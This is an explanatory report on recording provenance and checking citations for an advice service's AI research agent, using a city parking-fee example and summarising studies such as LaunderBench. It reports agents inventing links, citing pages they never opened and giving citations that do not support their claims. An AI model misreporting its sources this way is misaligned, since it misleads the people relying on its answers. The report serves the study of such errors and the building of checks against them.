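| Field | Entry | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Database first (only an expired schedule), then a web search of the city's site | Repeat the search |
| Publisher | City council | Compare it with the list of official publishers |
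| Final address | rivertown.example/fees/2026 | Open the document |
| Document version | Parking fees 2026, version 1, in force from July 1, 2026 | See whether a later version has replaced it |
| Retrieval time | December 4, 2026, 14:05 UTC | Know which day's text the agent read |
| Exact passage | "Residential permit, first vehicle: $120" | Compare it with the answer |
| Stored copy and hash | File 4417 in the service's archive, with its SHA-256 hash | Read the text even if the city removes it |
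| Sources the page relies on | None; this document sets the fee | Follow the price to its origin |

Search tools often reuse stored copies of pages, so the recorded retrieval time should be when the copy left the city's server, if the tool reports it, not when the tenant asked the question. The recorded passage should include any condition on the price, such as the limit to a first vehicle.

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. If the service stores each document with its hash, anyone can later recompute the hash from the archived file and check whether it still matches. Changing $120 to $12 in the document would produce a completely different hash. But someone who can edit both the file and its stored hash can replace both, so the service should keep the hashes where the people and programs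 that edit the archive can't change them.

The last field differs most between good and bad sources. For the parking office's page, it would name the council's schedule. For the removals firm's moving guide, it would name the blog, if anyone had identified the blog as the source.

### Putting the chain in a standard form

If the advice service designed its own format, other institutions' software couldn't read it. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines a common model for the World Wide Web Consortium, with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a fee schedule. An activity, such as the research done to answer a tenant, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anyone or anything that bears some responsibility, so in PROV both the city council and the software that answers the tenant are agents.

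Relations connect the three. In PROV's notation, leaving out the lines that declare each item, the $120 answer looks like this:

```
wasAttributedTo(schedule-2026, council)
wasDerivedFrom(schedule-2026, schedule-2024,
               [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
wasInvalidatedBy(schedule-2024, -, 2026-07-01T00:00:00)
wasDerivedFrom(parking-page, schedule-2026,
               [prov:type='prov:PrimarySource'])

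used(research, schedule-2026, 2026-12-04T14:05:00)
used(research, parking-page, 2026-12-04T14:05:30)
wasGeneratedBy(answer, research, 2026-12-04T14:06:00)
wasDerivedFrom(answer, schedule-2026)

wasAssociatedWith(research, research-agent, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(research-agent, advice-service, research)
```

The agent read two pages here, but its answer derives from only one of them. Moreau and Missier make roughly the same distinction with a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. PROV has no rule for deciding when one thing derives from another, so the service still needs a person or a model to make that judgment.

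Invalidation covers the expired schedule, since an entity can stop being valid while the object still exists. For example, a voucher for a happy-hour drink is no longer valid after happy hour ends.

PROV also treats "primary source" as a relation between two things, not a type of document. The council's schedule is the primary source for the price on the parking page, but it would not be one for a claim about how many residents own cars.

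Once someone has recorded the derivations, software can follow them back from each cited page until it reaches pages with no earlier source. The number of different end points is the number of independent origins. The blog, the moving guide and the directory share one end point. The parking page and the schedule also share one, but theirs is the body that sets the fee.

A provenance record may be wrong or dishonest. The removals firm could attach one that names the city as the source of its $75 price. PROV therefore lets people group statements into a bundle, which can have its own author and date. A reader can then see that the removals firm, not the city, said where the price came from.

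### What a signature can prove

A digital signature makes it possible to check part of this. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard called Content Credentials for images, video, audio and documents. According to C2PA, when someone creates or edits a file, their software writes a set of statements about its origin and changes, adds a hash of the content, and signs the statements and hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the content or statements have changed since they were signed.

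The check also covers whether the signer appears on a known trust list. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the identity behind the signing key, and that identity may belong to software or a device. The core standard leaves the identity of people and organizations to extensions, so a valid credential on a fee schedule might establish only which PDF editor produced it. To confirm that the city signed it, the advice service would need a credential that identifies the city.

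Even then, a valid signature would not settle the price:

| File | Result of the check | Right price today? |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 schedule, signed by the city | Valid | Yes, $120 |
| The same file after someone changes $120 to $12 | Fails | No |
| 2024 schedule, signed by the city | Valid | No, $90 |
| Blog post, signed with trusted software | Valid | No, $75 |

C2PA says that provenance information alone can't show whether content is true. When asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, it answers "Maybe", because credentials are optional and people can remove them from a file. Most city fee schedules probably have none, and an agent that rejected every document without credentials would have few sources left to use.

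Signatures would help most with copies. If the city's schedule appeared on another website, the agent could check the signature to confirm that the text was still the city's. On the city's own site, the web address already provides much of that assurance, although a signature could reveal a change made by an intruder who didn't have the city's key.

The standard now covers web pages. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the documentation for a software library, lists three methods from version 2.4 for embedding a credential: invisible characters in plain text, comment blocks in structured text, and script or link elements in HTML. An agent's tools may strip these out before the model sees the page, as they apparently do with machine-readable dates. The software that fetches the page would have to check the credential before that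 happens and pass the result to the model.

### Getting the text from the publisher's own server

A publisher could also send its provenance data along with each passage. In *From Crawled to Published*, Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2025) propose a system in which publishers prepare their own content for agents, instead of leaving search companies to copy it and cut it up. They posted the proposal in November 2025 and have since revised it.

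Each publisher runs a server that responds to queries with passages, tables or other small units of content. A separate directory service, the resolver, stores a short summary of each source and the address of its server. The tenant's agent would query the resolver for sources on the city's parking permits, get the address of the city's server, and query that server directly. The passage would arrive with its source, title and date. The resolver never stores the full text, so no central copy can go out of date.

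Chen and colleagues tested a prototype with ten servers and GPT-5 mini as the answering model. They used 100 questions from each of three collections, and compared the prototype with the same model searching the open web:

| Questions | Prototype | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| One figure from a company's financial filing | 79% | 19% |
| Comparison across several companies' filings | 63% | 54% |
| Facts from Wikipedia | 86% | 86% |
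| Puzzles that combine many obscure clues | 79% | 38% |

On the single-figure questions, the web agent usually found the right company but gave the wrong number. The web holds original filings, later corrections and figures from data sites, and their numbers often differ. For one company's earnings per share, the agent found −$30.92 instead of the filing's −$0.12, because changes in the number of shares had altered the figure. The tenant's three prices are a smaller example of the same problem.

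The comparison favors the prototype, since its servers held the documents with the answers and the web agent had to find them. A fairer comparison is with a single central index of the same documents. The prototype was three to four times as accurate as that index on the filings and about equal on Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to each search covering fewer documents. Filings from different companies look almost identical, so choosing the company first helps, and choosing the city first would presumably help for the same reason.

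The prototype had no real publishers and only ten servers, so the results can't show how well the resolver would choose among thousands of cities. The provenance fields are also only advisory, because nobody signs or verifies them. If two official figures conflict, the agent can use the fields to see where each came from, but not to determine which is right. The publisher controls the text and can replace a passage without notice, so the advice service would still need its own stored copy.

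### Five pages that repeat one guess

A complete record helps little if the model ignores it when writing the answer. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, November 2026) tested this for citation laundering, which means presenting a claim as well established when all its apparent sources go back to one weak origin.

They built 100 scenarios about invented people, places and things, so that no model could know the answers beforehand. In one, four pages, including an encyclopedia and a trade news site, state without caveats that "Karneth bronze" melts at 924 °C. All four cite a fifth page, where a hobbyist who melts scraps in a garage admits that the figure is a guess and that he or she has no data. In other scenarios, the citations form a single chain, or two chains that look separate but lead to the same source. Other weak origins include forum guesses, unsourced wiki edits, low-quality articles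 written to attract search traffic, and satire that later pages repeated as fact.

Ninety-six of the scenarios also have a control in which at least two independent primary sources support the claim. In the bronze control, these are a laboratory report and an entry in an alloy registry. Without these controls, a model that doubted every claim would appear to perform very well.

Each model received the five pages, with a note of which page cited which, and had to answer the question and state how well established the answer was. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each answer presented the claim as established. Its decisions matched the majority view of five human volunteers on all 72 answers that both had judged. Jiao and colleagues ran the main test on July 2 and 3, 2026:

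| Model | Weak claims called established | Controls called established |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |

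Seven models accepted between 29% and 96% of the weak claims, while the other five accepted at most 5%. Most of the seven are old or cheap, but developers often use cheap models to read pages for a larger agent. Price is also a poor guide to which models accept weak claims. In extra tests, the inexpensive GPT-5 mini accepted none of them and o4-mini accepted 32%.

GPT-4o-mini called the bronze figure "well established" because multiple sources documented it. The six models with the highest rates gave this kind of reason in 79% of their mistaken answers. They relied on the number of pages that repeated a claim, as a tenant might rely on the three links that gave $75.

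An explicit warning nearly eliminated the problem. When one of the pages had an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source, no model presented more than 4% of the claims as established. This depended partly on the instructions to be accurate about the strength of the evidence. When told only to answer the question, GPT-4o-mini missed the warning in 28 of 100 cases.

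### Whether models follow the citations

A model could score well by noticing that the hobbyist sounds unsure, without tracing any citations. To separate the two abilities, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of cases in the same neutral style. The cases in each pair differed only in two citation links, so that all the pages led back to one registry entry in one version and to two independent entries in the other.

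| Model | One origin: called established | Two origins: called established |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| o3 | 12 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Of the twelve models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 responded strongly to the links. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the team tested separately, did too, with 18 and 99. Sonnet and Haiku had done well in the main test because they noticed weak wording in the original entries. When the team rewrote those entries as personal guesses, every model became cautious, calling at most 4 of 100 claims established in either version.

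The blogger's post doesn't call itself a guess, so a model that relies on wording could easily accept it, along with its two copies.

Giving a model the chain of citations doesn't necessarily help. On 30 of the scenarios, GPT-4o-mini received a map of which page cited which and still called 22 of the claims established. Listing the pages where the chains ended reduced the number to 6, and stating the conclusion plainly, such as "circular reporting", reduced it to none. So a provenance record for such a model should include a verdict on the sources as well as the links between them.

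### What gets lost between two agents

In large research agents, one model often reads the pages and another writes the answer from its summary. Jiao and colleagues tested this handoff with four OpenAI models. Each model read the five pages, wrote a short summary, and labeled the claim's sources as independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting, or unknown. The same model then wrote the answer without seeing the pages.

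| Model | Weak cases it labeled correctly | Called established, from its summary alone | Called established, with its own label attached | Called established, with Claude Opus 4.8's summary and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 73 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 97 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
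| GPT-4.1 | 92 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

GPT-4o correctly labeled nearly every weak case when the form required a label. Its summaries usually left that judgment out, so 76 of the 100 answers written from them presented the claim as established. Attaching the label reduced that number to 3, the three cases GPT-4o had mislabeled. The two smaller models gained less because their labels were often wrong.

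Claude Opus 4.8 labeled all 100 weak cases correctly. Given its summary and label, the four answering models called none of 400 weak claims established and accepted all 384 controls. Jiao and colleagues note that these models were following the label, so the scores don't show that they had learned to judge sources.

A label written as a fixed English sentence worked as well as one written as structured data, and the answers followed the label even when it contradicted a confident summary. Free prose was slightly worse. When Opus explained the claim's grounding in its own words, the answers still rejected all the weak claims but accepted only 344 of the 384 controls, because the prose added unnecessary doubts. The service should therefore have software copy the verdict unchanged from one step to the next instead of asking each model to restate it.

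This can also save money when many answers use the same judgment. At July 2026 prices, summarizing and labeling 1,000 sets of pages cost about $11.30 with Opus and about $1.40 with GPT-5 mini, which also labeled all 100 weak cases correctly. Writing 1,000 answers from the results cost about nine cents.

### When the verdict is wrong

Because the answering models follow the labels, labeling mistakes carry over into their answers. In another run, GPT-4.1-mini did the labeling and wrongly marked 41 of the 100 weak cases as having independent primary sources. Each of the four answering models saw each of those labels once, and 159 of the resulting 164 answers called the claim established. When the label was correct, none of the 236 answers did.

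If the reading model marked the blog, the moving guide and the directory as three independent sources, $75 would probably appear as well established in nearly every later answer. The record would make the error look more trustworthy, and the answering models would not have the pages needed to detect it. The service should have a person check a sample of the verdicts against the stored copies.

It should also test the labeling model on both sound and weak claims. Of the 20 models Jiao and colleagues tested, nine labeled everything correctly, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mistral-7B caught all 100 weak cases but labeled only one of the 96 controls correctly, because it treated nearly every claim as weak.

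The labels fit the tenant's question badly. "Independent primary sources" requires at least two sources, but the permit fee has only one, the council's schedule, which every correct page repeats. The original set had no label for a single good source, so the team added a count of independent sources to the record it released. The count would be one whether the claim came from the council or the blogger, so the advice service would also need a field for whether the origin is the official publisher for that fact. It can fill in that field from its own list.

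### What the invented cases leave out

The percentages depend on the scenarios. Claude Opus wrote the original 100, and o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 30 new ones. The average rate for the five commercial models among the seven fell from 67% on the original set to 31% on o3's and 39% on Gemini's, but those five still made the mistake more often than the five careful models. The rates for the two Qwen models changed much more, with Qwen2.5-32B falling from 70% to 7% (2 of 30) on o3's set. An institution can use the results to identify a weakness to test for, but not to predict how often its agent will make the mistake.

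All the scenarios were in English, and each handoff carried only one claim. A real report may contain dozens of claims, and a model could attach the right verdict to the wrong sentence.

The largest gap is that every page in the main test came with a note of what it cited. The moving guide doesn't credit the blogger, so software would have to find the connection through links, quotations, similar wording and publication dates, any of which can be missing or misleading. Two sites may also use the same phrase because both copied a third page that the search never found. Jiao and colleagues didn't test whether a system can reconstruct such chains. If the service can't establish a page's source, it should record the source as "unknown", since a blank field might make the page seem independent.

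A small test suggests that the problem occurs with real pages as well as invented ones. The team collected 20 documented cases of circular reporting or copying, such as the claim that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. Given pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Claude Opus 4.8 presented one, though Opus sometimes drew on prior knowledge that a claim was false. Adding a page that explained the false claim's history reduced these counts to one and zero.

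For ten of the cases, the team instead added the unsourced Wikipedia edit where the false claim had first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still presented seven of the ten claims as established, the same number as without the edit, because it treated the edit as another source supporting the claim.

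## Checking citations before and after an answer is given

A provenance record can tell the advice service where the $120 came from, but the service still has to check that the record is right and that the answer matches it. This takes five checks, each designed for an error that the others don't look for:

| Check | A citation that fails it |
|---|---|
| The page opens | "$120", linked to an address on the city's site that never existed |
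| Its final host belongs to the claimed publisher | "The city charges $120", linked to a private site that copied the price |
| The version is in force | "$90", linked to the city's 2024 schedule |
| The cited passage supports the claim | "$120 a month", linked to the 2026 schedule, which charges $120 a year |
| The supporting sources are independent | "Two city pages confirm $102", linked to two pages with the same typing mistake |

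The correct answer, $120 a year with a link to the council's 2026 schedule, passes all of these checks. It has only one source, but the council sets the fee and the answer includes no claim that other sources confirm it.

The $102 answer passes every check except independence. Suppose a web editor typed $102 instead of $120 on the parking page, and a colleague copied the figure into the city's guide for new residents. Both pages load, belong to the city, are current and list $102. Tracing the figure to its origin is the only way to discover that both pages repeat one person's typo and that the agent never read the council's schedule.

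The service can check the address, publisher and version as soon as the agent finds a page. It can check support and independence once there is a draft, before the tenant sees anything. If it stores the answer, it should check the address and version again from time to time.

### Missing pages and expired versions

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links from ten models and research agents, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links didn't open. Between 3% and 13% of the links didn't open and also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. A later study, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), found made-up links in only 1% to 2% of citations, although it tested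 different systems on different questions.

Broken links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their links, the share of broken links fell from 4.9–16.0% to below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had rejected. The service's software should therefore make the final decision about which links to include.

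The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors or required payment. In a sample of 600 such links, 89% led to pages that were live or blocked. The service should record unclassified links as "could not check" and have a person open the important ones.

If the record includes dates, the service can check the version by comparing them. Otherwise, it might ask a model whether the document looks current. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests models on this task with deliberately incomplete records. It scores the reason a model gives as well as its verdict, because a model can easily flag a document for the wrong reason. For example, a model might reject the 2024 schedule just because its title contains an old year, and then reject a 2009 parking ordinance that is still in force.

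### Checking support claim by claim

Software usually checks a draft's citations in four steps. It splits the draft into claims, retrieves the passage cited for each, uses a model to judge whether the passage supports the claim, and then keeps, repairs or removes the claim. For example, "A permit costs $120 a year, and each household can have two" contains two claims. If the cited schedule confirms the price but allows only one permit per household, the software keeps the first claim and repairs or removes the second.

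The judging model needs strict instructions. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of research reports, tells its judge to preserve every condition and date, to count a source that supports only part of a claim as partial support, and not to treat a failed download as a contradiction. The judge must also rate the citation and the fact separately, and it can't use other sources to make up for a bad citation. For example, an answer that gives the correct $120 but links to the 2024 schedule would pass on the fact but fail on the citation.

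Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways of dealing with unsupported claims. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. A detector picked out 916 suspect answers, which software split into 7,926 claims. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then judged each claim against its source. The team turned the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" into a support score:

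support = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 were eligible for repair. In one, a model had written that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible prison term but not the date. Removal deleted the whole claim, substitution replaced it with the source's own sentence about the 15 years, and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." The software rejected any substitute or rewrite that contained a name, date or number missing from the source, or that failed a second support check. It deleted claims that had no acceptable repair.

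| | Untouched | Removal | Source text | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Answers with unsupported content, according to Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| According to Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| According to Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges found that removal left the fewest answers with unsupported content, while rewriting kept the most claims. But the study measured only whether models rated the answers as supported, not whether the repairs made them more correct or useful. In one case, the software replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu, and the study counted the claim as kept.

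The repairs also affected many sound claims. Among the claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could compare with the human markings, the support check caught 86% of the unsupported ones, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. The check led to edits in 83.5% of the answers that people had marked as clean. An institution that automatically removed claims at this threshold would lose many supported ones. For a short answer about a fee or a deadline, it would be safer to send a failed claim back to the agent or to a person, since deleting it could leave the tenant with no answer, or with a price but not its conditions.

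### Working links and unsupported facts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, audited research reports from 14 models. The team, from the accounting firm PwC, used 130 research questions. Their software matched each link to the sentences it covered, downloaded the page and scored whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts. These are six of the models:

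| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and skims the page will nearly always find the right subject, and may check no further. The last column is probably somewhat too harsh, because the software applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge counted uncertain cases as failures. Newer models may also do better. Seo and colleagues found that choosing a suitable source and citing it faithfully are separate matters, so a list of official publishers won't fix unfaithful citations.

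When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models had too much material to keep track of. Citations therefore need more checking when an agent searches more. Several rounds of search had improved accuracy in the civic test, but that test scored only the chosen answers, not whether the citations supported them.

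*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors in multi-agent systems to the agent that introduced them by comparing each agent's output with what it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembles the final reports introduced 84.7% of the errors in them. About 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The researchers told this agent not to use uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of another agent's notes, which raised the share of claims supported by their citations by about 5%. The method is only a rough guide, since it agreed with human reviewers on 76% of 50 sentences.

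### A judge with a checklist

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test from Ohio State University and Amazon for research agents, simplifies the judge's task by breaking it into small questions. Each of its 130 tasks has its own judge agent, a program that extracts prices, names and links from an answer and uses the model o4-mini to compare each statement with the cited page. The judge checks for invented or expired links, statements with no link, and statements that the linked page doesn't support.

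The questions form a tree, and each question at the bottom gets a 0 or a 1. Some are critical, and failing one gives the whole branch a 0. If all the critical questions pass, the branch's score is the average of the others, or 1 if there are no others. For the tenant's answer, the critical question might be whether the city's schedule supports the price, and the others whether the answer explains how to apply and who is eligible. An answer that gave a supported price and explained how to apply, but left out who is eligible, would score 0.5. If the price were unsupported, the answer would score 0 regardless of the other two questions.

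The judges were very accurate. A person repeated 720 of their decisions and disagreed with 35. The person was wrong in 27 of those cases and the judges were wrong in seven, four of them because the evidence was in a collapsed section of a page. But building the tasks and judges took more than 1,000 hours of human work, so this accuracy may not carry over to a judge that gets a new question with no checklist. An advice service could still write checklists for its most common questions.

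*Mind2Web 2* accepts a claim if at least one cited source supports it. In one case, an agent cited one source that gave the year as 2016 and another that gave 2017, and the judge accepted 2016. The two mistyped city pages would pass this test because each supports $102.

### Finding copies among the sources

Repeated sources are common even in correct answers. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed a correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several web addresses that traced back to the same origin. In another 12.5%, it did not mention that its sources conflicted.

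Software can find exact copies by comparing wording. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used this method on 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. In a separate test, the method detected 92% of lightly edited copies but none of the articles that a language model had reworded.

To catch reworded copies, the team counted the names, numbers and quotations in the later article and calculated how many were new:

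novelty = items missing from the earlier article / all items in the later article

A novelty score below 0.4 marks a likely copy. If the removals firm's moving guide contains five such items and four also appear in the blog post, its novelty is 1/5, or 0.2. The test correctly flagged 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it flagged just 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own. It could also wrongly flag more short pages about a fee, since even independent authors would mention the same city and price.

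A model used to judge claims can become too strict when it is told that several reports share a source. When Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that three reports all reprinted one wire story, it rejected every claim about invented people, true or false. A model like that might reject a claim about the council's fee because every page that states the fee got it from the council.

### When a source has an interest in the answer

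A citation can pass all five checks and still mislead. Suppose the tenant asks which removals firm to hire, and the agent recommends one because a moving guide praises it, without mentioning that the firm wrote the guide. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a rule for deciding when to fault such an answer. It depends on four questions:

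| Condition | Question | The moving guide |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship (*I*) | Does the source have a tie to the subject of the question? | Yes, the firm wrote it |
| Adoption (*A*) | Does the answer adopt the source's claim? | Yes |
| Materiality (*M*) | Does the tie affect how a reader should take the claim? | Yes |
| Disclosure (*D*) | Does the answer adequately disclose the tie? | No |

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the result is

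omission = *I* × *A* × *M* × (1 − *D*)

The answer is at fault only if the result is 1, as it is here. If the agent had written "according to the firm's own guide", *D* would be 1 and the result 0. If the agent had used the guide only for the firm's phone number, *M* would probably be 0.

A case stays unresolved if any of the four judgments is unknown. An auditor who finds no payment from the firm to the neighbourhood directory hasn't shown that the directory is independent, and Zhou and colleagues don't want missing evidence to count as a clean result. They require all four judgments even when one would settle the case. For example, an agent's answer that discloses the tie can't be at fault, but the case stays unresolved until someone records the other three judgments.

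Because the rule is so strict, it resolves only 16 of the 81 possible combinations of yes, no and unknown for the four questions. A looser rule that cleared an answer as soon as one condition failed would resolve 66. The team has tested the rule only on artificial records with the judgments already filled in. The software applied the formula correctly, but nobody yet knows whether people can agree on what is material, or how often real answers omit such ties.

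### Excerpts from pages that nobody opened

Agents often cite a page after reading only the excerpt in the search results. In *The Library You Can't Crawl*, Campos and Schwartz (2026) ran 241 financial questions through two search providers. The agents accepted nearly 30,000 excerpts as evidence but tried to open the original page only 3.3% of the time with one provider and 4.8% with the other. Nearly half of the pages the agents tried didn't open. Campos and Schwartz work for AlphaSense, which sells licensed data and benefits if the open web looks unreliable.

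Research on other systems has found similar results. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that, depending on the questions, OpenAI's Luna opened 9% to 19% of the links it cited and OpenAI's Sol opened 16% to 30%. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1.1% to 3.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 2.3%. The Claude figures may understate how much those models read, because their search results arrive encrypted and could contain long stretches of a page.

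*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that answers based only on excerpts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Unfaithful citations fell from 6.4% to 2.3%. The models chose when to open a page, so the two groups of answers may also have involved different kinds of questions. Even so, the service should have its software open every cited page before the support check. If a page blocks the software, the excerpt alone shouldn't be enough to pass the check.

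### Judges that make the same mistakes

A model that checks an answer may share the mistakes of the model that wrote it. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

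*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* the correlation. The errors of the most accurate judges were even more closely related, including those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and another kind of judging model.

A model is likely to approve an answer after the claims it rejected have been removed, and the repair study may contain an example. Its support check and one of its three judges were the same Qwen model. Removal produced the largest improvement with that judge, at 39 percentage points, compared with 26 with the Llama judge and 4 with the Gemma judge.

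*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote among disagreeing judges can't solve this, because there is still no correct answer to check the vote against. It recommends testing judges on cases that people have labeled. The advice service could label a few hundred of its own citations, including expired schedules and copied prices, and test any new judge on them.

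### Cost and human review

*Understanding before verifying* (2026), which describes an automatic citation checker for academic papers, estimates a cost of $0.011 per citation, or $110 for 10,000, mostly for retrieving the source. At that price, checking an answer with 5.8 citations, the average for the Icelandic web answers, would cost about six cents. A publisher with a large workload could save money by checking the most important claims first, which for a tenants' service would be prices, deadlines and eligibility rules.

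Human review costs far more, but people can notice what an answer leaves out. In *DealsFlow* (2026), which describes an agent that assesses start-ups for investors, two reviewers checked 240 cited claims in 20 reports. They found 84.2% of the claims fully supported, but 14 of the reports needed at least one correction. Of the 29 corrections, 12 toned down overstated or partly supported claims, 8 removed or replaced unsupported ones, 6 added missing material and 3 repaired citations. The reviewers also found nine important issues that the reports omitted.

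A citation check can't find omissions, because it starts from the claims in the answer. If the city halves the fee for tenants on low incomes, an answer that gives only the $120 price could pass every check and still cost the tenant $60. People are less dependable at comparing hundreds of statements with their sources, as the 27 human mistakes in *Mind2Web 2* suggest. The service should leave most of that comparison to software and have its staff look for omissions, open the pages that the software couldn't read, and review answers about evictions before they go out.
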